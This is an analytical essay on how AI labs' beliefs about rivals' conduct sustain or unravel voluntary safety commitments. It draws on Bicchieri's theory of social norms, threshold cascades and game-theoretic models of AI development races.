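# How beliefs about rivals' conduct sustain or unravel voluntary AI lab safety commitments

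## Voluntary safety commitments and the two kinds of expectation

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will handle the dangers of its models, made when no law requires the company to make or keep it. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete for the same customers and staff, and each watches what the others release. Whether a lab keeps a burdensome promise therefore depends partly on what its leaders believe about its rivals.

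Researchers who study social norms distinguish two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what relevant others do or will do. A normative expectation is a belief that relevant others think one ought to do something and may punish one for failing to. A lab can hold either without the other, and a promise that depends on only one will break under different conditions from a promise that depends on both.

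### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The central one is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The companies agreed to look in particular at biological, chemical and cyber risks and at whether a model can copy itself. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to reward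 outsiders who report flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish a report on each significant new model. Two vaguer points cover research on societal risks and the use of AI for problems such as cancer detection. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The scope clause already ties each company's duties to the other companies' products. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which includes GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" moves with time, a company that trails the leader can release a model without having to red-team it or report on it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien also pointed out that the companies did not explain how red-team results would affect release decisions.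 A company could find something alarming, report it and still release the model without violating its commitments.

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 went further on this point. The UK government reported that sixteen companies, some from China and the Middle East, agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Those that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

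A company writes its own safety framework, a document that typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon), and the safeguards the company promises to have in place once a model reaches them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such documents in 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they share tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. At the end of that year, six Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies also rewrite these documents when they choose. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the earliest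 from September 2023.

### Why a kept promise can cost ground

Suppose a lab finishes training a model and its safety framework requires six weeks of tests, followed by new safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. During those weeks the lab pays staff and computing bills for a product it cannot yet sell, while a rival that skips the tests can sign up customers. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. Companies that neglect safety move faster and spend less, and they may capture a market or a technological lead, so the others feel pressure to neglect it too.

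Wildeford also lists pressures on companies to keep their commitments. If governments and the public are paying attention, a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation and may provoke legislation. Negligence law can add to this pressure. When courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they often look at what similar companies do, so a common safety practice can become a legal standard. These pressures did not stop Google from withdrawing its 2018 pledge to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, which it did in early 2025, citing competition.

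### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

The most exact account of how such expectations support a rule comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It applies to mixed-motive games, that is, situations like the prisoner's dilemma in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation and P a population. In the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri counts R as a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets these conditions:

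1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and that it applies to S.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow R in S, provided that
   - (a) she believes that enough of P follows R in S (the empirical expectation), and either
   - (b) she believes that enough of P expects her to follow it (the normative expectation), or
   - (b′) she believes that enough of P expects this of her, wants it, and may reward or punish her (the normative expectation with sanctions).

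People who meet these conditions are conditional followers of R. The population follows the norm only when enough of the conditional followers hold the expectations in question. A norm can therefore exist without being followed, because everybody knows the rule and would keep it if they expected others to, but too few do. A person's compliance threshold is the number of others who must comply before she does, and Bicchieri allows it to vary from person to person. In small groups, she expects practically every member to be a conditional follower. That is a demanding standard for an industry with a handful of leading companies, since one defector among five labs is a fifth of the population.

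Bicchieri restated the definition for field work in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017). "Enough of P" becomes most people in one's reference network, the people whose conduct and approval matter to the person deciding. For example, a father arranging his daughter's marriage does not care what people do in far-away villages (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, 2014). The 2017 book also ties normative expectations to other people's personal normative beliefs, their own views of what ought to be done. The "ought" has to be more than advice. Friends may think a man ought to diet, but they will not punish him for eating. Likewise, an investor who thinks a lab would be wise to test its models to avoid a lawsuit has not given the lab a normative expectation in this sense.

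The definition requires both kinds of expectation because neither is enough on its own. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that when a rule is burdensome to follow, knowing that everyone else follows it can tempt people to free-ride, so they also need to believe that others demand compliance and may punish violations. To illustrate why normative expectations alone fail, Bicchieri imagines someone who has encountered lies everywhere and then learns that people expect him to tell the truth. He would probably think the demand illegitimate and feel no guilt about ignoring it.

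When both expectations are in place, the game changes for players who follow the norm. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. Bicchieri's norm follower instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third and cooperating alone last, so the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. But the norm follower doesn't know whether the other player ranks the outcomes the same way, and has to estimate the probability. Seeing the other player defect lowers that estimate, and the norm follower may go back to defecting too.

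*Norms in the Wild / Book Review* (2017) contains an objection to preferences that depend on beliefs. According to the review, what a person wants should depend on what others do, and only the person's choice should depend on beliefs about them. This seems correct, and it helps clarify the position of AI labs. A lab's leaders care whether a rival tests its models, but they have to act on a belief about this because they cannot observe the testing themselves. Better evidence could therefore change what they do even if what they want stays the same.

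### One practice, several possible reasons

A lab might test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. An outside observer sees the tests and the report, but the lab could have quite different kinds of reasons for them, and Bicchieri's classification depends on those reasons.

The lab may test out of habit, because testing meets its own needs. Bicchieri calls such a habit a custom when many people share it, as with carrying an umbrella in the rain. The White House text cites a need of this kind when it describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". A lab with this motive does not care whether its rivals test.

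Testing could also be a descriptive norm, a pattern that people prefer to follow as long as others do, without feeling that anyone demands it. Bicchieri mentions portfolio managers who make similar investments because a loss looks less bad when everybody else has suffered it. A lab might run the usual tests for a similar reason. If its model later causes harm, the lab can say it took the same precautions as other labs, which could help it considerably if a court has to decide whether it was negligent.

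A convention is a descriptive norm that solves a coordination problem, where each party does best by matching the others, so nobody is tempted to deviate. Driving on the right is the textbook example. The decision to test at all is hardly like this, because skipping the tests saves money, but the choice of *which* tests to run might be a convention if labs want results that customers and regulators can compare.

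Some executives may believe it is wrong to release a model without checking whether it could help someone kill people. For them testing is a moral rule, and they would test whatever rivals did and whatever anyone thought. Testing is a social norm for a lab that would rather save the six weeks but is willing to spend them as long as its rivals also test and the people who matter to it think it should.

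Bicchieri argues that the same rule can be a moral matter for one person and a social norm for another. A head of safety and a head of sales at the same company could easily differ in this way. She suggests looking at how people excuse a breach. Someone who defends an unfair division of money by saying that others are unfair too shows that his fairness was always conditional. By this standard, Google's appeal to competition marks its weapons pledge as conditional, or at least as one the company was content to present that way. But an excuse can hide a different motive, such as the value of defence contracts.

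### Changing one belief at a time

Finding that labs test and expect each other to test does not show that they test because of the expectation. In winter the residents of Philadelphia wear warm clothes and expect their neighbours to do so, but that is not why they dress warmly. Bicchieri recalls that when computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University walked through the snow in T-shirts and flip-flops, nobody else was persuaded to take off a coat.

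To say that an expectation causes conduct is to say that without it, other things being equal, the conduct would have been different. Bicchieri's test follows directly: change that expectation alone and see whether behaviour changes. In an experiment, the researcher tells one group of participants how earlier participants behaved, tells a control group nothing, and compares what the two groups do. To test a normative expectation, the researcher varies what participants believe others approve of. Applied to a lab that now tests its models, the definitions give these predictions:

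| Why the lab tests | Its leaders learn that rivals have stopped testing | Its leaders learn that nobody who matters to them still thinks they ought to test |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Testing continues | Testing continues |
| Moral rule | Testing continues | Testing continues |
| Descriptive norm or convention | Testing stops | Testing continues |
| Social norm | Testing stops | Testing stops |

Habit and moral conviction look the same here. To distinguish them, one would have to ask whether the lab would keep testing if the tests turned out not to help the product.

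Researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs to a few rich and secretive companies. Bicchieri offers a less precise substitute, which is to ask people what they would do if most people in their reference network behaved differently. Several labs have in effect answered this question through clauses in their safety frameworks that tie their own conduct to that of rivals. Apart from such statements, outsiders have to look for events that change what labs know about each other while the law and the market stay roughly the same. Such events are rare, and other things usually change at the same time.

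Asking people what they approve of is a poor substitute for asking what they expect, because approval and conduct can differ widely. Bicchieri reproduces UNICEF figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Burkina Faso in 2006, prevalence was 72.5 percent, but only 11.1 percent of women supported the practice. In Chad in 2004, prevalence was 44.9 percent and support was 49.4 percent. Bicchieri could not explain the gap in Burkina Faso because, as far as she knew, the surveys had asked women about their attitudes but never about their expectations.

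One possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Each conforms in public and assumes that the others conform out of conviction. Landlords interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s made a milder misjudgment of the same kind. All of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. According to Bicchieri, pluralistic ignorance thrives where people can observe each other's behaviour but cannot speak openly about their reasons. Frontier labs fit that description fairly well. Their releases are public but many of their internal doubts are not, and as Ee and O'Brien note, some researchers had worried that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety. The fact that labs race does not show whether their leaders misread one another in this way.

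### Companies are not people

All these definitions concern people's beliefs, preferences and feelings of guilt. A company has no mind, so it is unclear what it could mean for one to hold an expectation. John Lawless makes a related criticism in *Social Norms and Social Practices*. He argues that theories like Bicchieri's are wrong to treat individuals' attitudes as more basic than norms, because social relationships do so much to shape what individuals choose. If he is right, one cannot explain an industry by adding up its chief executives' private opinions, because working in the industry helped form those opinions.

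The simplest reply is that the people who approve a release, such as a chief executive and perhaps a board or safety committee, have expectations in the ordinary sense. Bicchieri treats a norm as reducible to the beliefs and desires of those who take part in it, and says that the population may be a group of only a few members. On this reading, "the lab expects its rivals to test" is shorthand for a claim about the people who must approve a release. They may well disagree. Safety researchers may hear from friends at other labs that testing there is thorough, while the sales staff hear only that a competitor is about to launch. What the lab does then depends on whose belief governs the decision, and a change of chief executive could suddenly alter its compliance threshold.

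Another reply starts from Bicchieri's method. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions to act in certain ways, without claiming to describe conscious thoughts. She presents her definition as a rational reconstruction, which is justified only if it yields predictions that could turn out false. Companies have dispositions in this sense, which show in their release procedures, testing budgets and record of responses when a competitor moved first. If a lab regularly shortens its tests after a rival launches early, an observer can ascribe a conditional preference to it without supposing that it has a mind. This reply is the more useful of the two because outsiders can check a pattern of conduct but not a chief executive's beliefs.

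There is some evidence that organisations watch each other, as Bicchieri's account requires. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) describes how the scientific publishers Springer, *Science* and *JAMA* quickly ruled that ChatGPT could not be the author of a paper. Baronchelli argues that because institutions in a sector watch one another, a standard may come from whichever institution moved first or has the most prestige, even if a better standard exists. This supports the empirical half of Bicchieri's account. It supports the normative half much less, because Baronchelli uses "norm" loosely enough to include regulations. *Ethical Climate as Social Norm* applies Bicchieri's conditions to people inside organisations, but not to relations between competing companies.

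Part of Bicchieri's theory applies poorly to companies. She gives three motives for meeting other people's normative expectations: fear of punishment, the wish to please, and acceptance that the expectation is legitimate. A company can respond to a threatened loss through its ordinary commercial planning, but the other two motives have to come from the people who work there. Condition (b′), the version with sanctions, should therefore account for most compliance among labs, and condition (b) should matter mainly where leaders or indispensable staff personally accept the demand.

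A lab's empirical expectations are almost entirely about its rivals, because only they can take its market while it is testing. Normative expectations come from a wider circle that includes researchers who can turn down a job offer, governments that can legislate and customers who can leave. Bicchieri's 2017 definition uses a single reference network for both expectations, which suits a small community better than an industry. A footnote in the 2006 book fits labs better. It covers cases where one group imposes a norm on another, and the expectations about conformity then concern only the target group. The two expectations can therefore move in opposite directions for a lab. Public demands for caution may grow just as the lab's leaders become convinced that a competitor is cutting corners.

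### What expectations add to incentives

For many company decisions, incentives are a sufficient explanation, and the distinction between the two kinds of expectation is unnecessary because a normative expectation backed by sanctions amounts to a forecast of punishment. But fines, profits and legal duties do not always settle what a company will do. If each lab's leaders would hold back as long as the others did, the same incentives are compatible with an industry in which every lab tests and with one in which none does. The outcome depends on what the leaders believe about one another, and those beliefs can change, or be mistaken, while every fine and price stays the same.

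The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose a lab's leaders are willing to test and feel that others think they should, but suspect that rivals have quietly stopped. Evidence that the rivals still test could keep the lab testing, while another open letter about responsibility probably would not. If the leaders are instead sure that their rivals test but believe nobody would mind if they skipped it themselves, more evidence of the rivals' testing could make them less likely to test. In the prisoner's dilemma that Bicchieri uses as an illustration, a player who defects gets 4 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other also defects, so a player who is confident that the other will cooperate expects to gain more by defecting.

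The account could be wrong about labs. If their testing changed with the law and the market, but never when their leaders learned something new about what rivals did or what other people thought of them, then incentives alone would explain the testing.

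## What game theory says about restraint that depends on rivals

When a lab learns that a rival has stopped testing its models, it may stop too, for any of three reasons. First, restraint may now cost it more sales, because customers who would have waited for its next model can buy the rival's instead. Second, restraint may achieve less, because holding back a dangerous model protects few people if the rival already sells one like it. This is the marginal risk argument, and some companies have written versions of it into their safety policies. Third, the lab's leaders may feel that nobody can fairly hold them to a rule that others ignore, even if they still think testing is affordable and useful.

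A large rival that drops its tests and launches early gives the lab all three reasons at once, so an observer cannot tell which of them moved it. Other news separates them:

| What the lab learns | Cost of restraint | Effect of restraint | Force of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that kept all its safety promises has launched a better product | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A group that nobody expected to comply has put an equally dangerous model online for free, and the lab has lost no customers to it | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
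| A rival with a much weaker model has secretly skipped tests it had promised | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weakens |

A lab that cuts its tests after losing customers to a careful competitor is responding to cost. If it keeps testing despite those losses but stops when it learns that a minor rival has cheated, it is behaving like one of Bicchieri's conditional followers.

The reasons also differ in what happens when the rival reforms. Once the rival tests again, a lab that gave up restraint to protect its sales has less to lose by resuming, so the norm can recover. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so a lab that gave up restraint because it had become pointless has no reason to resume. However, a company that is really worried about sales can easily describe its decision as a judgment about marginal risk.

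### A two-company example

In this example, two labs must each choose between racing and restraint, which means testing fully before release. Each number is the value of an outcome to the lab that is choosing.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both labs race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained themselves. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is ahead by 2 − p, which is at least 1, so a lab does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will restrain itself.

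Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival carries an additional cost g, because the lab's leaders feel guilty or because researchers and customers punish the lab. Racing alone is then worth 5 − g, and restraint pays when

4p > p(5 − g) + 2(1 − p), that is, when p > 2/(1 + g).

Since p cannot exceed 1, the norm has an effect only if g is greater than 1. The lab restrains itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/3 when g = 2, or above 1/2 when g = 3. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which restraint is each lab's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will also restrain itself. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing.

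The empirical expectation is p. The normative expectation affects g, which is zero if neither the lab itself nor anyone whose opinion matters to it thinks it ought to hold back. Both p and g must be high enough to satisfy the formula, since a high p doesn't help if g is below 1, nor does a large g if p is near zero.

A lab that races loses g only if its rival restrains itself, so the penalty deters racing much less than one of the same size that applies whatever the rival does. If leaders thought racing was wrong regardless of the rival's conduct, they would subtract g from both outcomes of racing, and restraint would be the better choice when p > 2 − g. With g = 2, any chance of a restrained rival would be enough. A legal fine on every company that skips its tests works the same way.

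The probability p also depends on what the rival expects of the lab, because the rival is making the same calculation. A rival with a strong norm cost will still race if it expects the lab to race, so the lab has to estimate both what its rival wants and what its rival believes about the lab. Two labs that would both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because each doubts that the other trusts it to hold back.

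### The norm term in Bicchieri's utility function

Bicchieri gives the general form of this norm cost in an appendix to *The Grammar of Society*. The utility of player i, when the players choose the combination of strategies s, is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max over s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ of max over m ≠ j of { πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0 }

Here πᵢ(s) is player i's ordinary payoff, and kᵢ ≥ 0 measures i's sensitivity to the norm. Player j is whoever breaks the norm, and s₋ⱼ is what everyone else does. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm prescribes for j in response, and L₋ⱼ is the set of cases in which it prescribes anything for j. The expression in braces is what another player m loses because j broke the norm, and the function takes the largest such loss. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) explain in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* that the function applies when the conditions for following the norm hold, including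 both expectations.

In the two-lab example, the norm requires a lab to restrain itself only if its rival does. A lab that races against a restrained rival reduces the rival's payoff from 4 to 0, a loss of 4. So g = 4k, and the norm begins to matter when k exceeds 1/4.

In the full function, unlike in the simple example, a player who is sensitive to the norm dislikes being the victim of a breach as well as committing one, so a lab that restrains itself alone gets −4k instead of 0. Restraint then pays only when p > (2 + g)/(1 + 2g). With g = 2, the required probability rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and it stays above one half however large g becomes. (Bicchieri gives one half as the requirement in her own numerical example, but the function yields 5/7 with her payoffs and k = 2.) If leaders resent being cheated as much as they dislike cheating, a stronger norm cannot replace confidence in the rival.

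Bicchieri and Sontuoso also describe a later version that multiplies the norm term by a switch, which is 1 if the player believes that all the others will follow some rule and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, only the material payoff remains. This formalizes the idea that a norm stops binding when others ignore it.

The function measures a breach by the harm to other players, which suits AI labs badly because the only other player in this game is the competitor. A lab that releases an untested model wrongs the public far more than it wrongs a company that loses some sales. Adding the public as a player would increase the penalty for breaking the norm. It would also raise the question of why that penalty should vanish when the rival races, since the public is still at risk.

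### Changing the payoffs instead of the beliefs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that favour cooperation between developers. The first is high trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate, which is p in the example. The other four concern payoffs. They are shared upside (mutual restraint is valuable), shared downside (mutual racing is bad), low exposure (a lab loses little by restraining itself alone) and low advantage (a lab gains little by racing alone).

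In the assurance game with g = 2, a lab needs to believe there is at least a 2/3 probability that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5 lowers that threshold to 1/2. So does lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, raising the payoff for lone restraint from 0 to 1, or cutting the payoff for racing alone by one more point. Labs that trust each other very little might therefore still restrain themselves if several of these payoffs changed slightly in these directions.

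Labs can also be wrong about the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends correcting the belief that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks, the habit of looking at relative instead of absolute gains, and exaggerated beliefs about how much developers' interests conflict. A lab that thinks in these ways could refuse to restrain itself even if it correctly predicts what its rivals will do.

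### How one departure can become many

With more than two labs, each has to consider how many of the others comply. People may have different thresholds for complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that they may also have different beliefs about how many others follow a norm.

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how differences in people's thresholds affect what a group does. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the perceived benefits of joining exceed the perceived drawbacks. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 instead had threshold 2, only one person would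 riot. Because the two crowds are almost identical but behave so differently, Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does. In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r.

The same process can destroy compliance. Suppose six companies, A to F, all follow a testing rule. A will comply even if no other company does, B requires one other complier, C two, D three, E four and F five. While everyone complies, each company sees five others complying and has no reason to leave. Then A gets a new owner, who drops the rule. F now sees four compliers and leaves. E sees only B, C and D, and leaves as well. D then sees two, C sees one and B sees none, so they leave too. This is a cascade, in which each defection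 reduces the number of compliers below the next company's threshold. If F had required four compliers instead of five, it would have stayed when A left, and so would everyone else.

The outcome also depends on which company leaves first. If F does, each of the other five still sees four rivals complying, which is enough for all of them to stay. If E leaves first, F follows, but no one else does. The most companies leave when the first to go is the one whose commitment didn't depend on its rivals.

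A false belief can start the same chain. Suppose A is still testing, but a mistaken report convinces the other five that A has stopped. F counts four companies still complying and leaves, E then counts three and leaves, and D, C and B follow as before. A ends up testing alone. Because the other five have stopped, someone who looks only at the result would find the original suspicion reasonable. If F alone had believed the report, the others would have stayed, so a rumour shared across an industry can do far more damage than one company's error.

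In principle, correcting the report reverses the process. B learns that A is testing and resumes its own testing, C then sees two labs complying and does the same, and eventually F resumes too. But a lab that has dismissed its testing staff or promised customers an earlier release may need to see more labs complying before it resumes testing than it would have needed to continue.

All this assumes that companies can see one another's conduct and misread it only occasionally. Private opinions are harder to see. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. A government that looks unshakeable can then lose its support after a slight increase in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applies the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who concealed their opposition misled everyone,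 including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

Lab executives could be concealing either a dislike of safety commitments or a wish for restraint. If they praise the commitments in public but privately regard them as a burden, the commitments will look solid until one company drops them without being punished. If they say that racing is inevitable but privately wish to slow down, the race may be fragile, and one credible move towards restraint could prompt others. The second case is pluralistic ignorance. Since executives have reasons to conceal either view, their public statements do not show which case applies.

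The six-company cascade probably exaggerates how precisely real companies respond to a count. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make collective behaviour less sensitive to small changes in thresholds, and so more predictable. A lab might keep testing for a while after its threshold has been crossed because its staff resist the change or its next model is not ready, which would give others time to return. The count may also be the wrong measure, because a lab could ignore four small companies and watch only the one that competes for its largest customers.

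### When knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Formal models of AI races mostly leave out norms and predict how far competition alone will reduce safety. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

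Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its level of precaution s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team wins with probability 1/n, and if it does, the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, teams take every precaution. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer because cutting corners does less to help a team win.

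Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn about capabilities. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions. With full information, the leader's precaution equals its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means a dangerous project. A weak team that knows only its own capability also takes risks. The last row is an exception to the rule that more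 information is worse, because when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, letting every team know all capabilities can be safer than letting each know only its own.

The information in this model concerns how *capable* rivals are, not how they test for safety, so the model doesn't show that labs should keep their safety testing secret. It assumes that teams correctly predict one another's precautions, which rules out a lab wrongly suspecting a rival of skipping tests. The teams also choose only once, so none can promise to hold back if the others do, or respond when someone breaks that promise. The paper does warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

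*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and plays the role of enmity. Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85 but gives a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. If W is zero, a country gains nothing by coming first and has no reason to take the risk. Beliefs about how much the winner will gain may therefore matter as much as beliefs about what the rival will do.

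Labs may also race because they distrust a rival's competence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when players differ, or believe they differ, in how likely their AI is to be misaligned. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals might think that slowing down would let a less careful lab take the lead. It would then see restraint as harmful, which is a stronger claim than the marginal risk argument. If every lab reasons this way, all of them will speed up because each thinks it is the safest one to lead.

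### Promises that someone can punish

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model developers who can choose whether to make a binding promise. Two developers work through many rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs money in every round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed s, but the developer loses all its benefits with probability pᵣ. Strategies spread through a population of 100 as players copy those who do well.

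When the prize is large and the race short, the risk of losing everything divides the results into three zones:

- If pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development spreads by itself.
- If pᵣ is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development spreads and also gives the developers a better result as a group.
- Between these limits the developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, this zone of conflict covers risks from 33 to 78 percent.

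Before the race, either of two developers can offer to commit to safety, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Some players promise and keep their word, some promise and cheat, and others refuse to promise and develop either safely or unsafely. Another group promises, keeps its word and punishes a partner who cheats. Punishment slows both the cheater and the punisher. An outside institution can do the punishing instead.

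In the zone of conflict, the punishing strategy dominates when risk is lower, and safe developers who need no agreement dominate when it is higher. Conditional restraint explains much of this result. Players willing to commit develop unsafely when the other player refuses, so refusing does not give anyone a safe partner to exploit. Where punishing lowers the punisher's payoff nearly as much as the cheat's, some players who promise and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises are effective only if peers or an institution enforce them.

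The White House commitments of 2023 had no such enforcement, so this result gives them little support. The model also assumes that a partner discovers the cheating. Its case against punishing all unsafe development depends on a measure of welfare that counts developers' gains and losses but not the harm from accidents to anyone else. If that harm were included, the zone in which unsafe development is the better result would shrink and might disappear.

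### Pacing when each firm can respond

In several models from 2026, rivals can change course during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment, and safety advances at a fixed speed v between those limits. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety work has reached. If it goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap between capability and safety widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival advances, with α greater than β.

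The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing, and permanent joint pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − v)(α − β) to (1 − v)α | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing is possible, and racing whatever happens is not |

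Between the two limits, firms that face the same hazard and the same market can end up either racing or pacing, although both would do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1 and v = 1/2, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. By the paper's formulas, two equal firms each get 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if they pace forever and about 0.34 if they race. But against a rival determined to race, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Outside this range, expectations matter much less, which supports the earlier point that incentives alone are sometimes a sufficient explanation.

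The prospect of a race keeps each firm from breaking the arrangement. Both firms pace until either departs, and then both race for ever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards no higher than the upper limit, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when each firm does at least as well from it as from mutual racing at every stage. The threat depends only on the empirical expectation that the rival will respond, not on guilt or disapproval. It is also severe, since one misread signal would end restraint permanently.

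Pacing works only if the firms can see each other. If a model stays hidden inside the company for a period L before release, a firm that cheats can race unseen and build a lead of L(1 − v). In the middle range, pacing survives only if L is short enough. In the illustration, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the limit is about 0.61 units of time. At that limit, the hidden lead would raise the cheating firm's profit by about 84 percent. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that pacing can survive some secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer, could shorten the delay.

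This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose only once, so a leader that sees a close rival can only cut its precautions. In the later model, firms act over time, so they can use the same information to check whether a rival is still pacing and respond if it is not. Real labs can respond, so the later model is closer to their situation, though the earlier one might fit better in a final sprint that leaves no time for a response.

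The marginal risk argument also applies in an extreme form to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because danger depends only on the more capable firm. A firm that trails a racing rival therefore does not reduce danger at all by slowing down. In the paper's version of pacing, the trailing firm develops at full speed until it catches up. The assumption that only the leader matters is too favourable to the argument if danger also comes from misuse or accidents at each company separately, because a second dangerous AI model then adds a second source of harm.

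### What the race models leave out

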